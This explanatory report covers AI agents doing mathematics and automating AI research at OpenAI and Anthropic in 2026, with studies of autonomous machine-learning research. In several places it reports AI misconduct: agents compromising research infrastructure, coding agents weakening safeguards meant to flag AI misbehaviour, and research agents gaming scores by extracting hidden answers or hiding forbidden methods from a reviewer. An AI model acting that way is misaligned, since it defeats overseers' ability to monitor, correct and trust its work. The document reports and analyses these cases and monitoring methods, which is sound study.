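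Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that by May 2026, peer-reviewed journals had accepted proofs by AxiomProver. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that a general-purpose model had solved a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős in 1946. Axiom's Ken Ono called the two companies' work "complementary, but different", since Axiom publishes a readable paper with a proof that Lean can check. General models soon began producing Lean proofs too, on a much larger scale.

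### Three projects in 2026

In the late summer and autumn of 2026, three companies used groups of agents on mathematics far beyond competition problems. OpenAI's agents solved an open problem (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026), while Anthropic's and Axiom's formalised mathematicians' existing proofs (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*; Axiom, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026).

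| | Navier–Stokes | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the problem | OpenAI researchers | Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher | Axiom's mathematicians and engineers |
| Agents | About 10,000 | Dozens | Dozens |
| How they divided the work | Groups tried different versions and approaches | Agents chose theorems from a shared map | Agents followed a plan divided into milestones |
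| Model or system | An unreleased OpenAI model; GPT-6 Astra for the Lean version | An unreleased general-purpose Claude model | AxiomProver |
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version | 11 days | 24 days |
| What checked the result | Lean | Lean and two further checking tools | Lean |

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations break down. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

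OpenAI began on 1 September 2026, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It put its new model to work on all those still open and on some easier problems. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups of agents tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents soon solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. The researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

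People therefore chose the problem, moved resources to the most promising work and arranged for the groups to share ideas, while the agents did the mathematics. This is what Drexler meant by guidance. The guide may not need to be an expert. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a project from August 2026 in which an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked a Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain points all lie on one line. Using about 60 agents, the model proved that more than 66% of them do, up from a previous best of about 42%.

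Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of OpenAI's success in the "millions of dollars". The agents had human work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to make fluid equations break down, and Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent about a year developing it with the help of language models. They published a proof for fluids that have no viscosity and are acted on by an outside force the day before OpenAI's announcement.

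Buckmaster says OpenAI started its project after hearing of the pair's progress. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the unpublished work, but says it cannot completely rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Drexler wanted developers to control what information each component receives. That is much harder when a company trains its models on data from many users and then applies them to problems that some of those users are working on.

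### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising the proof was a large job because it depends on many deep results that nobody had yet written in Lean. Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London is funded for this work until 2029, and even then expects to assume some results from the 1980s.

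Anthropic reports that Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues had built at Columbia University. The platform is built around a shared tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research group. An agent can use an unproved statement and leave its proof to another agent. Each proof is therefore a bounded task with a clear result, even though one general model does them all.

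People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. They wrote no other Lean and none of the mathematics. The agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects, so they filled in the details rather than finding the main ideas. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that the result reveals nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

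The agents also reviewed one another's statements to avoid wasting time trying to prove false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. The AI Scientist's repeated reviews had gained little from using several copies of one model, but here the copies did catch each other's mistakes, probably because an agent can calculate the consequences of a mathematical statement.

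The finished proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and is of little use as a library. Claude's own assessment found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. Moving to a newer version of Lean meant changing 26% of the files. Axiom's later paper, *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, describes a single library of 16 million lines that other proofs can use directly. The library, released in November 2026, covers a standard 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry.

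### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's agents turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean. According to a report in the Chinese business press, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. People were more involved than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, most of them engineers.

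Axiom found 34 places where it had to depart significantly from the published argument. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true but whose proof was wrong (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). Huxiu traces the error to a 1986 paper, which made a claim that fails for a particular group. To fill the gap, the system worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and proved a new result based on Solomon's work from 1976.

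This project is the best recent evidence for specialist systems, but it is less clear evidence for specialist models. AxiomProver is a set of agents built for one kind of work, and such a system could use general models, specially trained ones or both. The Fermat project shows that a general model can do similar work with the right platform. Mathematics also fits the explanation suggested earlier for why AlphaFold has remained a specialist system. Much mathematical knowledge is available as text, and Lean catches wrong proofs quickly, so a general model has less need for a separately trained prover.

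### What Lean does and does not check

Lean is a specialist that general models have not replaced. Like AlphaFold, it fits Drexler's definition of a service very well, since it reports whether a proof is valid and stops. Its kernel follows fixed, published rules and does not learn, so a mathematician can accept a proof without trusting or understanding the model that wrote it. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result, even though the model that produced the result was not publicly available.

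Somebody still has to check that the Lean statement means what people think it means. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement takes one line. Anthropic used the tool comparator to confirm that the agents had proved exactly that statement, without gaps and using only Lean's three standard axioms. The thousands of intermediate theorems need less scrutiny, because a badly chosen one cannot make the final theorem false. The Navier–Stokes statement is harder to check because it has to describe a moving fluid and the forces on it. Gusev and Bernal Neira count this check among the tasks for human reviewers.

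Lean can also contain mistakes. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug that let Lean accept a very short, invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic had also checked its much longer proof with nanoda, a separately written version of Lean's kernel, which accepted it. A false proof would have to get past both programs, which is the kind of protection Drexler hoped to get from diverse systems.

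None of these checks covers what the agents do while looking for a proof. OpenAI says it monitored its agents and kept them isolated, as it does in all evaluations of its most advanced models. But the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or more than eight a second, so people could have read only a small fraction of them as they arrived.

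## Coding agents at the companies that build AI

While OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, researchers used Codex to pass ideas between the groups. Codex is mainly used for programming, as is Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025. Both companies sell their coding agents and also use them to build their next models. Of the systems compared here, the agents come closest to automating AI research, the work Drexler had most in mind.

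### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a general model in a scaffold that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The model itself only produces text. When the text is a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the record that the model reads next. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why a training program has started crashing:

1. The model requests the error log, and the scaffold returns it.
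2. The model finds a function mentioned in the log, searches the project for it and reads the file.
3. It changes a line that looks wrong and runs the program again.
4. The program crashes with a different error, which the scaffold adds to the record.
5. The model undoes the change and tries another explanation, until the program runs and passes its tests.
6. It writes a summary for the engineer, who decides whether to keep the fix.

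AlphaEvolve needs a prewritten evaluator. A coding agent works from whatever feedback the computer gives and often chooses what to check. This makes it useful for many more tasks but makes its success harder to measure.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude found out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

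### From completing lines to finishing tasks

In 2023 programmers mostly used language models to complete the line they were typing, or asked a chatbot for a few lines and pasted them in. They ran the code and dealt with the errors themselves. In 2025 agents took over running the code and dealing with the errors, and by 2026 they could work for hours and delegate to other agents.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this change by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses 170 tasks from programming and research. Skilled people who know the field, but not the particular project, provide the times. For each model, the researchers then fit a curve to the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*:

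*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a human would need, though an agent may finish much faster. Anthropic cites horizons of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR put the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

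### OpenAI's "research intern"

In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, announced that the company had reached this goal. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't require the system to choose its own research questions, and it sets no minimum success rate. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

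By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and an agent that spends it on a dead end counts as much as one that finds a serious bug. The ratio is therefore not equivalent to three extra researchers for each person, although it may sound that way, as Jungco notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026).

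OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports how often agents finished tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day.

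EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, coding agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that required monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that required writing the software that runs finished models. One likely reason is that a failing training run often gives clear warning signs, while software for running models has to be correct and very fast across many machines.

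In interviews, OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and the amount of "AI slop", or careless, low-value output. But in answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the agents. If a team's output were proportional to its size, this would mean 60 people with agents could do the work of 100 without them, a gain of about two thirds in output per person.

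### What the success rates measure

OpenAI's figures cover tasks that its researchers happened to give to agents. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether the agent had succeeded in each session. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people doing the work. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may overstate the agents' success rate if outcomes are hardest to judge on the most difficult tasks. OpenAI changed the method for the November report, so the two reports' figures are not directly comparable.

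OpenAI acknowledges another problem with comparing March and October, which is that researchers change what they delegate as they learn what agents are good at. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing software for running models. If monitoring's share of these tasks rises from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of task.

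Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September report lists monitoring among the uses that grew most between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate more ambitious work, which would lower the success rate and hide some real improvement. Grouping tasks by length helps only partly, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. A fixed set of tasks, like METR's, avoids the problem but may not resemble researchers' daily work.

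### Anthropic's figures and who rated them

Anthropic has published several measures of how much Claude contributes to its own development. Most come from *When AI builds itself*, and the last comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026.

| Result | What it counts | Who or what rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in May 2026 | Lines of code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Software that traces where each line came from |
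| 8 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | Lines merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | A simple count |
| 76% in May 2026 | Sessions on the most open-ended problems in which Claude clearly succeeded without correction | A Claude model |
| About 4 times the output | Work done with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI at all | 130 research staff, about their own work |
| 26% in August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude led | Claude models |

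The 80% figure is probably a little low, because the tracing software misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically. But a high share of the code doesn't mean an equally large gain in productivity. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even with AI writing 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Anthropic agrees that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

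Anthropic also expects its staff's estimate of a fourfold gain to be somewhat too high. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited earlier research showing that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

The 26% figure was produced by the most elaborate method. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much they used AI. A separate Claude model then rated each kind of task on a scale from AL0, with no AI, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. "Led" means AL4, where Claude completes most of the task from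 a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weighted each task by the human working time it takes.

No category reached AL5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. In February, it had led less than 1% of the work. Such a steep rise can come from a modest improvement if many tasks were just below the threshold for leading. The rating method also has the same weakness as The AI Scientist's combined reviews, because a second Claude model may apply the same standard for leading as the first. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

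### Do people now describe tasks and judge results?

As Drexler expected, people at Anthropic no longer do most of the technical implementation themselves. One employee said in May 2026 that they had last written code about five months earlier. Anthropic's engineers now give Claude a goal and can often let it choose the method.

OpenAI's researchers likewise set the priorities. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence by itself, because a decision that directs months of work may take only a paragraph to write. But it fits OpenAI's statement that "humans are still central to AI development", which Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

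People also remain partly in the loop. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Drexler would have called this participation, which he expected to slow research down.

Anthropic tested whether Claude could also take over some of the judgement. Its researchers found 129 moments when a person had sent a research session in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model acted as judge and could see how the session had turned out. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this, but the test gives no reason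 to think they choose better than researchers in general.

Drexler's description fits least well when it comes to judging results. Agents write code faster than people can read it, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is added to the codebase. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

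Monitoring depends even more on software. In August 2026, Anthropic's real-time monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read the 50 or so most urgent. Monitoring takes place outside the loop without slowing it, as Drexler thought it could, but it runs mostly without people, and agents can interfere with it. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes.

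People can still stop the work. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down its model-training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Slowing research as a whole is harder. In August, new security rules for OpenAI's Astra model cut the computing used for experiments on that class of model by 59% within a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by shifting computing to other models.

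### The product that helps build its successor

Drexler's example of the separation between AI products and AI development was a translation program. A coding agent is different because customers pay for it to write software, which is also much of the work its developer needs done. An engineer at a bank and a researcher at Anthropic can use the same model in the same scaffold, one to fix a payments system and the other to fix the code that trains the next Claude.

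Claude Code and Codex have the skills for AI development, which Drexler expected products to lack. Developers have little reason to remove those skills, since customers want them too. Both agents do pass the narrower test of not rewriting themselves in use. An agent may edit the training code for a future model, but its own weights do not change. The next model is a separate product that people can test before release.

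But testing before release gives less protection than it used to. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview before the public did, and OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure from within. Drexler assumed that developers would finish testing a product before it started to act on the world. An AI company's own codebase and computing clusters are now among the first places a new model acts. A faulty model could therefore do damage, or introduce errors into its successor's training, before anyone decides whether to release it.

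### Where is the "self" in self-improvement?

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has changed meaning. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. Anthropic now uses the phrase for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The successor is a different model with different weights, so no system has to modify itself. Drexler rejected the older idea as unnecessary, and Anthropic's version is much closer to the loop he proposed, in which tools help make better tools.

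At present the loop depends on people. Researchers choose a problem, agents write code and run experiments, and researchers decide what to keep. A training run then combines the results into a new model, which powers better agents. If anything in this loop keeps its identity as it improves, it is the company, with its staff, codebase and computers. This counts in Drexler's favour, because no single system redesigns itself. But the work is much more concentrated than in the research community he had in mind, where separate groups adopt one another's tools. At Anthropic, one family of models writes most of the code, reviews it and rates how much of the work it did.

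Agents are also starting to contribute ideas. OpenAI's interviewees said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex helped produce key insights about the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" in staying better than the agents at coming up with ideas.

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has sped up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 people. They found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration,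 which would mean that progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and it covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that outsiders rely almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies for what they know about the automation of AI research.

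METR's result is still surprising given what Anthropic wrote earlier in the year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood's writer doubted this and guessed that researchers working about five times faster would be enough. If METR is right, either AI's contribution grew very quickly within months or Anthropic underestimated it.

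### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. Lambert says an intelligence explosion assumes that models keep producing better models in a closed loop, that each gain is larger than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency as it continues. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three assumptions, and expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

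A small calculation shows how much depends on friction. Suppose the first new model makes research faster by a fraction *g*, and each later model's gain is *r* times the one before. After *n* models, the speed of research is

*S* = (1 + *g*)(1 + *gr*)(1 + *gr*²) … (1 + *gr*ⁿ⁻¹)

If *g* is 0.5 and there is no friction, *r* is 1, and research is 7.6 times as fast after five models. If friction halves each gain, so that *r* is 0.5, research is 2.3 times as fast after five models and never gets past 2.4 times. Progress then continues at a higher but steady rate, which is roughly the straight line that Lambert expects. After two models, however, research is 2.25 times as fast without friction and 1.9 times as fast with it. Both speeds are within METR's interval, so a single measurement of a doubled pace can't settle the argument over whether the pace will keep rising.

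One of Lambert's three sources of friction is that the research agents can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert remembers the excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about programs that searched for better network designs, but says those programs never changed his job. Drexler had taken the same kind of program as evidence that AI research was already being automated. OpenAI's uneven success rates fit Lambert's point, although agents now troubleshoot infrastructure and propose training ideas, which is far more than those programs did.

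Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and agents running on similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. Lambert thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 of them at one problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project later used about that many, so the limit doesn't apply to every problem. But mathematicians can check a finished proof in Lean, while testing an idea for training a large model may require an expensive experiment.

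The last friction is competition for resources. People decide which projects get computing power, and Lambert doubts that they will give billions of dollars' worth of it to agents working entirely alone. OpenAI also expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

By Amdahl's law, if writing code takes 60% of a project's time and agents make it eight times faster, the whole project goes only 2.1 times faster. Anthropic accepts this reasoning but expects the time spent on the other 40% to shrink too. It argues that great new ideas are rare and that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well.

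METR's assessment gives Lambert's argument little support so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that extrapolation assumes the gains will not shrink, which is the point in dispute. Anthropic's overloaded code reviewers are one example of the friction Lambert describes. This friction slowed the loop for a time, and then the company gave part of the reviewers' job to Claude.

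## Agents that run machine-learning research on their own

Lambert's claim that agents are good mainly at improving a single score is hard to test inside a working company, where people and agents share most projects. In 2026 several groups tested it more directly by giving agents a whole machine-learning problem and leaving them to work on it for days. The agents did very well when a program could quickly score each attempt, but badly when they had to decide what a good answer would look like.

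### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

The simplest of these systems is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It lets a coding agent improve a program that trains a small language model. The program is a single file of about 630 lines, cut down from nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project for training chatbots. According to Karpathy's announcement, which Garry's List reproduces, the loop works like this:

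1. A person writes instructions for the agent in a text file.
2. The agent edits the training program. It might change the network's design, for example, or how fast the network learns.
3. The program trains a model for exactly five minutes on one AI chip.
4. It then measures the model's validation loss, which is its error in predicting text it did not train on.
5. If the loss has fallen, the agent saves the change and builds on it. If not, it tries something else.

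Each run lasts five minutes, so the loop can run 12 experiments an hour, or nearly 100 overnight. A change that helps the model learn but slows the program improves the result only if the benefit outweighs the lost training time. Because the time is fixed, the best settings depend on the chip, and people with different hardware can't compare their results directly.

Bansal (2026) reports in *Karpathy's Autoresearch* that agents made 110 changes to nanochat in 12 hours and lowered its loss without slowing training. Karpathy thinks the method will work for any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. According to Fortune (2026), he wants many agents to explore in parallel, like "a research community" of PhD students.

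Agents have also entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists it among the tasks on which agents have beaten expert human performance. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran about 100 autonomous attempts. Its instructions to the agents slightly overstated how much results vary by chance. In 62 of the runs, the agents measured this variation themselves, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

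Comparisons between agents and experts go back to METR's RE-Bench (2024), which tested both on the same seven research-engineering problems. Now that agents win some of these comparisons, METR has also begun to compare costs. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which money buys more improvement from people than from agents. METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs $2,500 of human labour.

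There is little sign yet that agents have transformed this kind of work as a whole. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that the discovery of security flaws has accelerated sharply, but the discovery of optimisations has not accelerated dramatically. It counts only public discoveries, so it would miss any that AI companies keep private.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

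In Anthropic's April 2026 study, agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a harder problem with an equally clear score. In this problem, a strong model has to learn a task from the judgments of a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

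PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak teacher's score, *S* is the strong student's score after learning from that teacher, and *C* is the score the student would reach if it learned from correct answers. If *W* is 60%, *S* is 65% and *C* is 80%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap between *W* and *C*.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

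The human baseline was modest. Two people working eight hours a day for a week have 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had. The people were also adapting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. One of the agents' simpler methods, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them.

Wen and colleagues gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as looking inside the model or giving some examples more weight. The agents then chose their own ideas and experiments and shared results on a forum. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents did worse because they rushed into full experiments when a small test would have shown that the idea was wrong. When the researchers left out the starting directions, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and progressed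 more slowly.

### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In programming, where the student had to judge whether code was correct, agents ran the code instead.

In another trick, agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction for one test example, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score rose or fell. They did this for the examples they were least sure of. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours.

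The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but the agents could still check their work against the test set without limit, so 0.97 probably overstates their performance. The transfer results are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and reduced performance on programming.

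The gain on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls the method tested there the agents' most effective, but the technical account gives that method's score as 0.78, so the agents' best method may never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their simple way of getting judgments from the model was at fault. They also accept that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

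### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was designed to make cheating harder and transfer more likely. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and inventing facts.

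Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest one.

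The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any benchmark data. They had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results, and a separate Claude model checked the code against the rules. For each failure, the researchers hid one additional benchmark from the agents.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea reduced the failure without harming the model's general abilities.

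In Anthropic's example, deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. The people also couldn't improve their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Some of the agents' lead is therefore luck, because even if 150 methods were equally good, random noise would make the best score about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average.

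Running the agents for long periods was cheap, however. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding chips, and paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour proposal.

Thirty runs that started from a researcher's proposal also did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents first read a survey of published research, so even those that chose their own direction had human ideas to work from. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique.

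This time the gains generalised well. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up when tested with Petri, a tool that tests a model's behaviour in simulated conversations. One likely reason for the improvement on April is that the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues had the agents optimise a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

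A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to hide from the reviewer that its method was forbidden. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none was a method the study reported. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed things that the agents also failed to recognise as cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because this model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning.

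In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for its Petri score, and Anthropic's full training has to cover much more than ten failures.

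### Finding a method as good as a published one

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced a harder test called InnovationEval. Agents must invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they have not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) used a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes.

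In InnovationEval, an agent starts from a strong existing method and has to improve a numerical score using a method that is new to the agent. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

Fable 5 found nothing that worked. Sol achieved a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had already learned. On a generous reading, this improvement was 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and after similar training time, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain.

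The three studies all report a share of some gap closed, but the gaps are very different.

| Study | A score of 0 means | A score of 1 means | Agents' best | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong, chat task | No better than the weak teacher | As good as learning from correct answers | 0.97 | 0.23, from two people tuning old methods for a week |
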